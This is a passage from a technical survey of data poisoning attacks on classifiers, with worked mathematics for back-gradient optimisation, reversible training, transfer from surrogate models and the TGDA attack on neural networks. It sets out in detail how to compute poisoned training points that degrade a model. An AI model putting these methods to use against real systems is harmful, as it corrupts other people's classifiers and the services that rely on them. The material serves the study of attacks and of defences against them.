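and the left-hand side is zero only when $\alpha = \sigma(\theta)$. Costa and colleagues replace every sigmoid with a free variable $\alpha$ and then require the sum of these expressions over all examples to be at most zero. Since none of them can be negative, each must be zero, and every $\alpha$ has to equal its sigmoid. When combined with the optimality condition, this requirement becomes a single convex constraint. A second substitution replaces each poisoned point $x_k$ with $h_k = \alpha_k x_k$, which makes the optimality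 condition linear. The only non-convex constraints left are

$$\alpha_k\theta_k = s_k\, w^\top h_k,$$

one for each poisoned point, where $s_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label.

Optimisation software can handle products like these by branch and bound. It divides the ranges of the variables into smaller boxes, bounds each product above and below by linear functions on each box, and solves the resulting convex problems. No attack can exceed the largest of their optimal values. A looser bound requires no search, because the learner could always set all its weights to zero, at a loss of $\log 2$ per example. Training therefore never ends with a total loss above $\log 2$ times the number of examples.

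Costa and colleagues first ran local searches from five random starts on eight datasets. They then gave the branch-and-bound solver an hour per problem, once with the direct formulation and once with the new one. The table shows five of the datasets, with poisoned points equal to 5% of the clean training set. The last two columns show the gap between the upper bound and the loss of the best attack found in any solver run, as a percentage of that loss.

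| Dataset | Drop in test accuracy (percentage points) | Gap, direct formulation | Gap, new formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 26.0 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| US colleges | 14.4 | 66.4% | 23.1% |
| Banknotes | 13.2 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| Breast biopsies | 1.4 | 227.1% | 62.1% |
| Stock market direction | 1.2 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

For the spam data, the best attack found was close to the strongest possible, since no choice of features for its poisoned points could raise the clean training loss by more than another 6%. For the biopsies, the small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of safety, because an attack with a much higher loss may exist. The narrow gap for the stock market data means little, because the clean model was right only 51% of the time and so had almost no predictive ability to destroy.

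Across all datasets and budgets, the gaps with the new formulation ranged from 4.2% to 78.3%, and none of the 128 solver runs proved its attack optimal. To avoid numerical trouble, the solver also kept each $\alpha$ slightly away from 0 and 1, so the ceilings apply to a marginally restricted problem. They also limit the loss, which can behave differently from accuracy. On the spam data, raising the budget from 5% to 20% increased the average loss from about 908 to 998, while the drop in test accuracy stayed at 26 to 27 points.

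## Back-gradient optimisation

A learner that stops before it reaches a minimum doesn't satisfy the optimality conditions, but it still computes its weights from the training data in a definite series of steps, and an attacker can differentiate each step. In back-gradient optimisation (2017), Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the fully trained model with the result of $T$ gradient steps, applied the chain rule to those steps in reverse order, and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

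### The forward pass

Gradient descent starts from weights $w_0$ and repeatedly moves them against the training gradient. Let $\mathcal{L}(x_c, w)$ stand for the learner's objective on the clean data plus the poisoned point at $x_c$, and let $\rho$ be the learner's step size, as distinct from the attacker's step size $\eta$. For $t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$, the learner does two things:

1. It computes the training gradient at the current weights, $g_t = \nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)$.
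2. It updates the weights, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \rho\, g_t$.

The output is $w_T$, and the attacker's objective is now the validation loss at $w_T$, whether or not training has converged.

In the least-squares example with the poisoned point at $x = 1$, the training gradient is $6w - 3$. Starting from $w_0 = 0$ with $\rho = 0.1$, the first gradient is −3 and the weight moves to 0.3. The second gradient is −1.2 and the weight moves to 0.42. If training stops there, at $T = 2$, the weight is 0.08 short of the minimum at 0.5.

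### The backward pass

The poisoned point contributes to every training gradient, so it affects $w_T$ through every step. An early contribution also changes the weights at which the learner computes all later gradients. The backward pass adds up these effects using two vectors that it updates as it goes. The vector $u$ holds the sensitivity of the final validation loss to the weights at the current stage of training, and $q$ holds the part of the attack gradient collected so far.

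At the end of training, $u = \nabla_w L(w_T)$ and $q = 0$. Then, for $t = T-1$ down to $0$:

1. $q \leftarrow q - \rho\,\big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)\big)\,u$. Moving the poisoned point changes the gradient used in this step, and therefore changes $w_{t+1}$. Multiplying by $u$ converts the change in $w_{t+1}$ into a change in the validation loss.
2. $u \leftarrow u - \rho\,\big(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)\big)\,u$. This line carries the sensitivity back from $w_{t+1}$ to $w_t$.

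When the loop ends, the attack gradient is $\nabla_{x_c}L + q$, where the first term is again the direct effect of the point on the validation loss. This order of calculation is called reverse-mode differentiation. It is known as backpropagation in neural network training, but here it runs through the steps of training rather than the layers of a network.

In the example, the Hessian is 6 and the mixed derivative at $x = 1$ is $2w + 2$. The derivative of the validation loss at the final weight is $0.42 - 1 = -0.58$.

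| Stage | Earlier weight $w_t$ | Mixed derivative | $q$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | – | – | 0 | −0.58 |
| After going back through step 2 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.151 | −0.232 |
| After going back through step 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.197 | −0.093 |

The attack gradient is 0.197, compared with 0.25 for a fully trained learner. Retraining confirms the value of 0.197. If the attacker moves the point to 1.01 and repeats the two steps, the validation loss rises from 0.1682 to 0.1702, a rate of about 0.198.

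Both lines of this calculation multiply a matrix of second derivatives by the vector $u$. The finite-difference trick from the implicit method gives each product from two ordinary gradients, without forming or inverting the Hessian. The backward pass therefore takes a small multiple of the time of the forward pass.

### Earlier uses of the idea

*Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* (Domke, 2012) developed the method for image models rather than attacks. These models clean or label an image by minimising an energy function, a score that is low for good outputs. Fitting them by implicit differentiation is slow because it requires an accurate minimisation for every training image. Domke instead defined the model's output as the result of a fixed number of optimisation steps and differentiated through those steps. The backward pass above is Domke's version for gradient descent in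 different notation. Domke also derived versions for gradient descent with momentum and for LBFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, applied the same calculus to hyperparameters, the settings usually fixed before training, such as step sizes and penalties. They pointed out that training data can count as hyperparameters too. In one experiment they started with ten blank images, one labelled for each digit, and adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on only those ten images would do well on 10,000 MNIST validation images. In a poisoning attack, the attacker makes the same calculation but moves the pixels in the opposite direction.

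### Running training backwards to save memory

The backward pass needs the weights in the reverse of the order in which training produced them. Maclaurin and colleagues explain that storing them all is impractical for large models, because the weights might take up a gigabyte and training might update them tens of thousands of times. Even 10,000 copies would take up ten terabytes.

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid storing the weights from training by recomputing each earlier set during the backward pass. They credit both Domke and Maclaurin with this method, but only Maclaurin and colleagues reversed the training. Domke's algorithms use the weights from the forward pass, and Domke suggested recomputing them forwards if memory ran short.

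The pseudocode of 2017 runs from $t = T$ down to $1$ and has four lines:

1. $q \leftarrow q - \rho\,\big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)\big)\,u$
2. $u \leftarrow u - \rho\,\big(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)\big)\,u$
3. $g_{t-1} = \nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)$
4. $w_{t-1} = w_t + \rho\, g_{t-1}$

The last two lines are meant to undo a training step, but line 3 computes the gradient at the later weights $w_t$, whereas the learner computed it at the earlier weights $w_{t-1}$. In the example, the second training step used the gradient at 0.3, which is −1.2. The reversal uses the gradient at 0.42, which is −0.48, and so returns to $0.42 - 0.048 = 0.372$ instead of 0.3. Reversing another step gives 0.295, although training started at 0. Lines 1 and 2 also take their derivatives at the later weights. Together, the two errors give an attack gradient of 0.228 instead of 0.197. Reversing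 each step before differentiating would reduce it only to 0.219, because the recovered weights would still be wrong.

An exact reversal has to solve

$$w_{t-1} = w_t + \rho\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_{t-1}),$$

where the unknown appears on both sides. The attacker can insert a guess on the right, compute a better guess, and repeat. Starting from 0.42, this gives 0.372, then 0.343, then 0.326, and eventually 0.3. The pseudocode stops after the first round. The repetition converges if the step size times the largest curvature is below 1 (here it is 0.6), but each extra round costs another training gradient.

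Rounding errors are a more serious obstacle. Each forward step in the example multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.4, so each exact reverse step must multiply that distance, and any rounding error in it, by 2.5. Over 60 steps the error grows by a factor of about $10^{24}$, while double-precision numbers carry only about 16 significant digits. Gradient descent brings different starting points so close together that, after enough steps, rounding erases the difference between them.

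For the attack, the approximate reversal can still be good enough. The table shows the example for longer training runs.

| Steps $T$ | Final weight | Exact gradient through the $T$ steps | Gradient from the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.197 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.244 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With ten steps, the pseudocode recovers a starting weight of 0.494, far from the true value of 0. The gradient is still correct to three decimals because the later steps remove nearly all of the early steps' influence. Early steps keep their influence longer in directions of low curvature, but the reversal is also more accurate there. If the step size times the curvature is 0.01, each reversed step introduces an error of only 0.01% in the distance to the minimum. This reasoning applies to objectives with constant curvature. The curvature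 of a neural network's objective changes during training, so errors in the recovered weights could affect the gradient.

### Exact reversal with momentum

Maclaurin and colleagues could reverse training exactly because their learner used momentum. It keeps a velocity $v$, which is a running average of past gradients, and moves the weights along it:

$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \rho\, v_{t+1}.$$

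The momentum constant $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old velocity survives each step. At the end of training, the final weights and the final velocity are both in memory, and together they determine the previous state:

$$w_t = w_{t+1} - \rho\, v_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The first formula recovers the earlier weights without a gradient. The second can then compute the gradient at those same weights, as the forward pass did, so there is no equation to solve.

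In the least-squares example with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.2$ and an initial velocity of 0, the first step gives a velocity of 1.5 and a weight of 0.3, and the second gives a velocity of 1.35 and a weight of 0.57. Reversing the second step gives a weight of $0.57 - 0.2 \times 1.35 = 0.3$. The gradient there is −1.2, so the velocity is $(1.35 - 0.6)/0.5 = 1.5$. Reversing the first step returns the weight and velocity to their starting values of 0. Plain gradient descent corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, for which the second formula divides by zero. The backward pass for momentum also tracks a third quantity, the sensitivity of the validation loss to the velocity.

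Without a correction for rounding, this version also fails on a real computer. Multiplying the velocity by $\gamma$ in the forward pass discards its lowest digits, and dividing by $\gamma$ in the backward pass magnifies the resulting error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error grows almost 38,000-fold over 100 steps. To preserve the lost digits, Maclaurin and colleagues stored weights and velocities as 64-bit integers, wrote $\gamma$ as a fraction $n/d$, and kept the remainder of each division in a separate integer, the buffer.

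Suppose $\gamma = 9/10$, one entry of the velocity is 1237, and the buffer holds 4. The multiplication takes these steps:

1. Multiply the buffer by 10 and add the last digit of the velocity, 7. The buffer is now 47.
2. Divide the velocity by 10 and drop the remainder, which leaves 123. Multiply by 9, which gives 1107.
3. Divide the buffer by 9. The quotient, 5, stays in the buffer, and the remainder, 2, goes into the velocity, which becomes 1109.

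To undo the multiplication, the computer performs the same operations with 9 and 10 exchanged. It recovers 47 as $5 \times 9 + 2$, then a velocity of $123 \times 10 + 7 = 1237$ and a buffer of 4. The multiplied velocity, 1109, is not exactly nine tenths of 1237, but the error affects only the last digits of a 64-bit number. Step 3 keeps the buffer small by moving part of its information into the velocity. Without step 3, the buffer would grow by more than three bits at every step.

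On average, the buffer grows by $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ bits per weight per step. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about 0.15 bits, roughly 200 times less than a 32-bit number takes. For $\gamma = 0.98$ it is 0.029 bits, about 1,000 times less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the history of a one-gigabyte network over 10,000 updates would shrink from ten terabytes to about 50 gigabytes.

### Checkpointing, or simply storing the weights

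Checkpointing saves memory by storing the weights at only some of the training steps, and it doesn't need to reverse the training updates. When the backward pass reaches a stretch between two stored points, it reruns training forwards from the earlier one and keeps the weights from that stretch in memory while it needs them. With 10,000 steps and a checkpoint at every hundredth, about 200 sets of weights are in memory at the peak instead of 10,000, and the extra computation is roughly one training run. The gradient is exact as long as the rerun uses the same data in the same order and reproduces the same arithmetic. Checkpointing works for any training rule, with or without momentum.

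Maclaurin and colleagues judged that checkpointing would still need too much memory for large networks trained on thousands of batches. For the one-gigabyte network, simple checkpointing takes about 200 gigabytes, four times as much as their reversible method. But Domke had already pointed to a nested form of checkpointing, which reruns some stretches of training several times so that storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. It would need far less memory than either method.

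The models in the 2017 attack were small enough to make reversal unnecessary. At 32 bits per weight, storing the weights from 60 steps of a logistic regression with 7,840 weights takes less than two megabytes. Even for a convolutional network with 450,000 weights, the largest model that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked, 200 steps would take about 360 megabytes. Two later papers share authors with the 2017 one, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), and their algorithms have no reversal step. They take each derivative at the weights from the forward pass, which gives the exact gradient of the truncated training run.

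### Time, memory and accuracy compared with the implicit method

The derivatives can also be computed during training, step by step. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared this forward mode with a reverse mode that does not require reversible training. In the least-squares example, forward mode tracks $dw_t/dx$, which is 0 at the start, −0.2 after one step and −0.34 after two. Multiplying the last value by −0.58 gives 0.197 again. Forward mode does not need the training history, but it must track a derivative for each combination of weight and poisoned feature.

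The next table follows the comparison in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, leaving out the terms for hyperparameters. $p$ is the number of weights, $k$ is the number of poisoned features, and $T$ is the number of truncated steps. Full training takes $T_{\text{full}}$ steps, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the objective. The entries show how computational requirements grow for a training set of fixed size.

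| Method | Time | Memory | Training must converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, full Hessian | $p^3$ | $p^2$ | yes |
| Implicit, conjugate gradients | $(T_{\text{full}} + \sqrt{\kappa})\,p$ | $k + p$ | yes |
| Reverse mode, all steps stored | $T p$ | $k + T p$ | no |
| Forward mode | $k\,T p$ | $k\,p$ | no |

Forward mode is impractical for poisoning images. One experiment in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* optimised 350 MNIST images (274,400 pixels) at once, and forward mode would have multiplied the training time by about that number of pixels. The time for reverse mode hardly depends on $k$. Reverse mode's advantage over conjugate gradients comes mostly from the difference between $T$ and $T_{\text{full}}$, so it may be small for a logistic regression that converges in a few hundred steps. It may be infeasible to train a large neural network to full convergence, in which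 case only the truncated method gives a gradient with a clear meaning.

Domke measured the trade-off on images. On a small denoising problem, 15 truncated steps with momentum or LBFGS gave results similar to those of the implicit method, and LBFGS needed far fewer gradient evaluations. With only a few steps, the truncated methods did worse. The implicit method was sensitive to its stopping tolerance. Domke tried values from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$ on a small problem, and $10^{-4}$ was the loosest that did not produce bad search directions. On a harder denoising task, truncated gradient descent fitted all 24 image filters in about 33 hours, while the implicit method with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ had fitted only 14 when the time ran out. Adding a filter sometimes raised the implicit method's training error, although a larger model should fit at least as well.

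Truncation may work less well in a poisoning attack than it did in these results. Domke's models ran the same number of optimisation steps in use as in training, so the truncated gradient was exactly right. An attacker who differentiates through 60 steps has the right gradient only if the victim also stops after 60 steps from the same starting point. If the victim trains to convergence, the correct value in the least-squares example is 0.25, and 0.197 is an underestimate.

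### Choosing the number of steps

To obtain stable gradients on spam and malware data, Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for small neural networks, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline, a linear classifier trained with squared error. They used 60 for logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits. The 2023 paper used between 140 and 500 steps for logistic regression on pairs of image classes. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used between 30 and 100 for models that predict numbers instead of classes, and the models they attacked trained for the same number of steps, with the same step size. They therefore assumed that the attacker knew when the learner would stop.

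How many steps are enough depends on the flattest directions of the objective. Where the curvature is $h$, and the mixed derivative changes little during training, $T$ steps capture a share

$$1 - (1 - \rho h)^T$$

of the effect that the poisoned point would have on the weights at full convergence. If $\rho h = 0.6$, as in the example, five steps capture 99%. If $\rho h = 0.01$, 60 steps capture only 45%, 200 steps capture 87%, and 500 steps capture 99%. The implicit gradient gives the most weight to these flat directions, so truncating too early hides some of the attacker's best opportunities.

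More steps take more time, and *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* warns that they can also make the attack overfit the validation data. The poisoned points then harm the model's performance more on the attacker's validation examples than on new inputs.

The number of steps must also be fixed in advance. Suppose the learner in the example instead stops as soon as the size of its training gradient falls below 0.48. If the poisoned point is just to the right of 1, the learner stops after two steps with a weight of about 0.42. If the point is just to the left of 1, the learner takes a third step and ends with a weight of about 0.47. The final weight jumps as the point crosses 1, so it has no derivative there. Domke gave this discontinuity as the most serious reason to prefer a fixed number of steps to a convergence threshold.

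### Kinks, jumps and unstable training

Muñoz-González and colleagues require each training update to be a smooth function of the weights and the data. Decision trees do not meet this condition, because training chooses among discrete splits, and moving a poisoned point slightly either changes which split is chosen or has no effect on the choice. Support vector machines violate it less obviously. Their hinge loss has a kink, so the update jumps whenever an example crosses the margin. Automatic differentiation software still returns a derivative, but that derivative leaves out the jumps.

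Smooth training can also produce useless gradients if the step size is too large. In the least-squares example, any step size above 1/3 makes the weight overshoot the minimum by more with each step. With a step size of 0.4 and ten steps, the attack gradient exceeds 1,000. Neural networks can behave erratically without diverging as obviously. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps and differentiated the final loss with respect to the step size. At high step sizes, the gradient described how the loss responded to tiny changes in step size, but not the loss's wider shape. They started from small step sizes and stopped optimising when the gradient began to grow. An attacker cannot choose the victim's step size but can use a smaller one in the surrogate, although the gradient then describes a somewhat different learner.

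### Random starting weights

For a convex learner with a single minimum, the starting weights matter only because training is truncated. In the example, the learner starts at 0 and the attack gradient after two steps is 0.197. If it starts at 1, the clean solution, two steps bring it to 0.58 and the gradient is 0.210. After ten steps, the gradient is 0.250 from either start.

Neural networks usually start from random weights, and different starts can lead to different final models however long training lasts. The attack gradient is computed for one training run, with its own random start and data order, so a poisoned point tuned to that run may have little effect in another. Maclaurin and colleagues met the same problem when optimising step sizes, and drew a new random seed for every gradient so that the result would not depend on one start. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues started linear models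 at zero and networks at random weights, and reinitialised the model before each update of the poisoned points. Averaging gradients over several starts would reduce the noise further, but each start adds another forward and backward pass.

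## What back-gradient attacks did to linear classifiers and small networks

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested back-gradient optimisation on spam, ransomware and handwritten digit data. The attacks seriously damaged linear classifiers and a network with ten hidden neurons, but had no significant effect on a convolutional network, the only deep model in the study. Each training set had at most 1,000 clean examples.

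### Spam and ransomware

The Spambase dataset contains 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. Each email has 54 binary features recording whether particular words occur in it. The Ransomware dataset contains 549 harmless programs and 530 samples of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Its 400 binary features record actions such as changes to the file system. The attacks targeted Adaline, logistic regression and the ten-neuron network on both datasets.

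In each run, the learner trained on 100 examples, the attacker used another 400 as validation data, and the rest served as test data. The attacker added up to 20 poisoned points, each of which began as a copy of a training example with its label flipped. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

Poisoning 15% of the Spambase training data, fewer than 20 emails, raised the error of the two linear models to about 30% and that of the network to about 25%. Labelling every email legitimate would give an error of 39%, so the poisoned linear filters were not much better than no filter. The damage on Ransomware was similar, but the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models, so its advantage on spam may have had more to do with the data than with the network.

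It is unclear whether an attacker could have sent these emails. Each feature records whether a word occurs in an email, so it must be 0 or 1, but gradient ascent changes features continuously. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe no step that rounds them back to 0 or 1, and rounding might weaken the attack.

### Handwritten digits

The MNIST experiments attacked a logistic regression classifier for all ten digits. In the error-generic attack, the learner trained on 1,000 images, the attacker had 1,000 for validation, and 8,000 were left for testing. Adding 60 poisoned images, just under 6% of the training set, almost doubled the error rate. Random label flips did much less damage. The error rose by a similar amount for most digits, although some, such as 5, were easier to poison.

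In the error-specific attack, the attacker wanted the model to classify 8s as 3s and didn't care what happened to the other digits. The validation objective therefore used only 8s, relabelled as 3s. The poisoned points started as 3s labelled 8 or 8s labelled 3. Adding 40 of them, just under 4% of the training set, raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were classified as 3s. The error rate on 3s rose slightly.

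The 4% figure understates the attack, because a training set of 1,000 digits contains only about 100 images each of 3 and 8. The attacker therefore added about one poisoned image for every five clean images of those digits. The overall error rate also understates the damage. About a tenth of the test images are 8s, so an extra 30 percentage points of error on them raises the overall rate by only about three points.

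### The convolutional network

Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters and let the poisoned data affect every layer, whereas Koh and Liang had poisoned only the top layer of a deep network. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and ten poisoned ones. They optimised the ten poisoned images one at a time, in two passes, and repeated the experiment on five data splits.

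A back-gradient attack with ten poisoning images raised the network's error slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

The poisoned images for logistic regression had visible changes, while those for the network were indistinguishable from the originals. The network may be hard to poison, or the gradient ascent may have stopped at a poor local optimum close to where it started. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not test a budget above 1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues called the lack of a fuller evaluation on deep networks the main limitation of their work.

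*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) dismisses the 2017 attacks on neural networks as ineffective because they reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This fairly describes the convolutional test but overlooks the ten-neuron network, whose error on spam reached 25%.

### Small training sets and full knowledge

Small training sets make these attacks look stronger. The Ransomware dataset has 400 features, but the learner was trained on only 100 clean examples, so the clean examples do not vary along about 300 independent directions in feature space. A poisoned point can easily change the weights in those directions.

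*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) ran the back-gradient attack on the digits 1 and 7 with training sets of different sizes, always with poisoned points equal to 3% of the training set. The attack weakened as the training set grew. In another test, on all ten digits of the full MNIST dataset, the attack with 3% poisoning reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 92.35% to 89.82%. This raised the error rate by about a third, whereas the 2017 attack had nearly doubled it, though with almost twice the share of poisoned points. Swapping labels by a fixed rule, with no optimisation, reduced accuracy to 90.83%. The back-gradient attack took 27 hours and reduced accuracy by one percentage point more than label swapping did.

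The dataset matters at least as much as its size. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, complain that many earlier tests used very small datasets and no competing attacks. They ran four other strong attacks on linear support vector machines, again with 3% poisoning. On any one dataset the attacks mostly did similar damage, but the datasets differed enormously:

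| Data | Increase in test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 and 6 against 9 | less than 4 |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | about 9 |
| Enron emails, spam against legitimate | more than 30 |

Suya and colleagues explain the differences by showing theoretically that linear classifiers resist poisoning when the classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the feasible set is small. Some pairs of digits come close to these conditions, but the Enron emails do not. The high error rates on Spambase may therefore reflect a weakness of linear spam filters as well as the tiny training set. The damage from simple label errors also varies between datasets. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, flipping 5% of the labels lowered the linear support vector machine's accuracy by 5.2 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, almost twice the loss on MNIST.

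Random label flips are also a weak baseline, since many of the copied examples lie in sparse regions where a wrong label does little harm. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, proposed an alternative for linear classifiers that needs little computation. The attacker mixes several real examples of one class, adjusts the mixture until it lies where that class is densest, and gives it the label of another class. This requires no retraining and no access to the victim's training data. With 300 or 400 training images, it did about as much damage as attacks based on the optimality conditions, and sometimes more when the target had weak regularisation. Outperforming random flips therefore does not show that attacking linear models requires bilevel optimisation.

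In the main experiments, the 2017 attackers also had perfect knowledge, including the exact training set. On spam and ransomware, they had four times as many clean examples for validation as the learner had for training. Even when they didn't know the learner, they had its real training data, so the study did not test an attacker who must collect substitute data.

### Transfer from one learner to another

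Poisoned points computed on a surrogate are useful only if they transfer, meaning they also harm the real model. Researchers had already shown transfer for evasion, but Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to test it systematically for poisoning. The first three rows of the table come from Spambase and Ransomware, and the last two from the three-digit test.

| Surrogate | Target | Effect on the target |
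|---|---|---|
| Adaline or logistic regression | the other linear model | about as strong as on the surrogate |
| Adaline or logistic regression | ten-neuron network | weaker, but noticeable |
| Ten-neuron network | either linear model | much weaker |
| Logistic regression | convolutional network | none |
| Convolutional network | logistic regression | similar to random label flips |

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an explanation based on the attack gradient. Let $g$ be the attack gradient for the target model and $\hat g$ the one for the surrogate. Suppose the attacker can move a poisoned point by a small distance $\varepsilon$. With full knowledge, the best move is along $g$, and it raises the target's validation loss by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along $\hat g$ instead, and the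 target's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they are 60 degrees apart, the transferred attack gains half as much as a direct one. If they are at right angles, moving the point gains nothing.

The length $\lVert g\rVert$ depends only on the target and measures how vulnerable it is. It tends to be larger for complex models, meaning weakly regularised ones. In a support vector machine, for example, the gradient is proportional to the poisoned point's weight $\alpha_c$, which can grow when regularisation is weak. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, measures how well the surrogate stands in for the target. They also consider how much the attacker's objective varies with the surrogate's training sample. If it varies a lot,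 a local optimum found on the surrogate may not exist for the target.

The formula covers only the harm from moving a point, but a copied example with a flipped label does some harm before it moves. This fits the last row of the table, where the images computed on the convolutional network had hardly changed, so $\varepsilon$ was close to zero and only the effect of the wrong labels remained.

To test the theory, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s, using 500 training images and up to 125 poisoned ones, and averaged the results over ten splits. They computed the poisoned images from the optimality conditions of surrogate models, which were support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers (linear models with squared error and a squared penalty). Each surrogate came in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The targets also included random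 forests and neural networks.

Demontis and colleagues found that, among targets using the same learning algorithm, weakly regularised ones were more vulnerable. The best surrogate was usually one whose complexity matched the target's, although strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates transferred better to linear targets in general. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. The surrogate's stability across training samples mattered less than it did for evasion, and among the support vector machines, less stable surrogates even transferred better.

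Some transferred attacks did more damage than direct attacks made with full knowledge of the target. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which gradient ascent can find better local optima. Perfect-knowledge experiments therefore do not give a true upper bound on the damage.

Random forests were fairly robust, and so were neural networks when the poisoning points came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. Such points tend to be visibly distorted digits, and Demontis and colleagues suggest that a flexible model can fit a few of these outliers without changing its predictions elsewhere. This may also explain why points generated using logistic regression failed against the convolutional network in 2017. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, supported most of these findings, but with only 300 training images it showed no significant difference between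 strongly and weakly regularised surrogates.

Not every attack fails to transfer in the opposite direction, from convolutional networks to logistic regression. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* uses a separate network to generate many poisoned images at once and keeps the original labels. Its transfer test added 3% poisoned images to the full MNIST dataset. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

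| Surrogate | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Images computed on the convolutional network harmed logistic regression more than images computed on logistic regression itself. The 2017 failure may therefore have come from ten poorly optimised images rather than the choice of surrogate. Images computed on logistic regression still had little effect on either network. But a more complex surrogate is not always better, because images from the three-layer network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 0.13 points.

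## Poisoning larger neural networks

In 2017, ten optimised poisoning images had almost no effect on a convolutional network, either because deep networks resist poisoning or because the optimisation failed to find effective images. Later attacks with stronger optimisation suggest that poor optimisation was the main reason.

That answer applies to attacks on overall accuracy, which must spoil predictions on inputs the attacker has never seen. All the clean training data counteract such an attack. An attack on one chosen input needs to change only one prediction. A backdoor needs to change predictions only when a hidden trigger is present, and clean data usually contain no examples of the trigger. Success at one of these aims is therefore weak evidence of success at the others.

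### Total gradient descent ascent

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that the back-gradient attack was weak against networks trained on the full MNIST dataset. With 3% poisoning, the attack ran for 2,153 hours, about three months, and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. It spent much of that time optimising the poisoned images one after another.

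The paper's own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), goes back to the attack gradient from the optimality conditions and solves the linear system with conjugate gradients. It does not retrain the learner fully between updates, and it optimises all the poisoned images together:

1. A generator network takes clean images and their labels and outputs altered images, which keep the original labels. Beforehand, the attacker trains the generator to reproduce its input, so that its first outputs look like ordinary images.
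2. The attacker computes the attack gradient at the learner's current weights and takes one step, which changes the generator's weights instead of individual pixels.
3. The learner takes 20 training steps on the clean and poisoned images, continuing from its current weights.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the end, a new model trains from scratch on the clean data and the final poisoned images, and its test accuracy measures the damage.

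On MNIST, 3% poisoning meant 1,260 images, with nearly a million pixels in total. The running time does not grow with the number of images, because the generator has the same number of weights however many it produces.

TGDA took 75 hours to lower the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11 points, which more than doubled the error rate, from 0.87% to 1.98%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, from 94.95% to 89.41%. This took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

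TGDA appears not to have reached the limit either. Without pretraining the generator, the drop for the convolutional network on MNIST shrank from 1.11 points to 0.41, so the result depended heavily on the starting point. For a three-layer network, taking 20 attacker steps for each learner step raised the drop from 1.50 points to 1.71, but took about ten times the computation. The attack gradient was also only approximate, because its derivation assumes that the learner has reached a minimum.

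### Which parameters poisoning can reach

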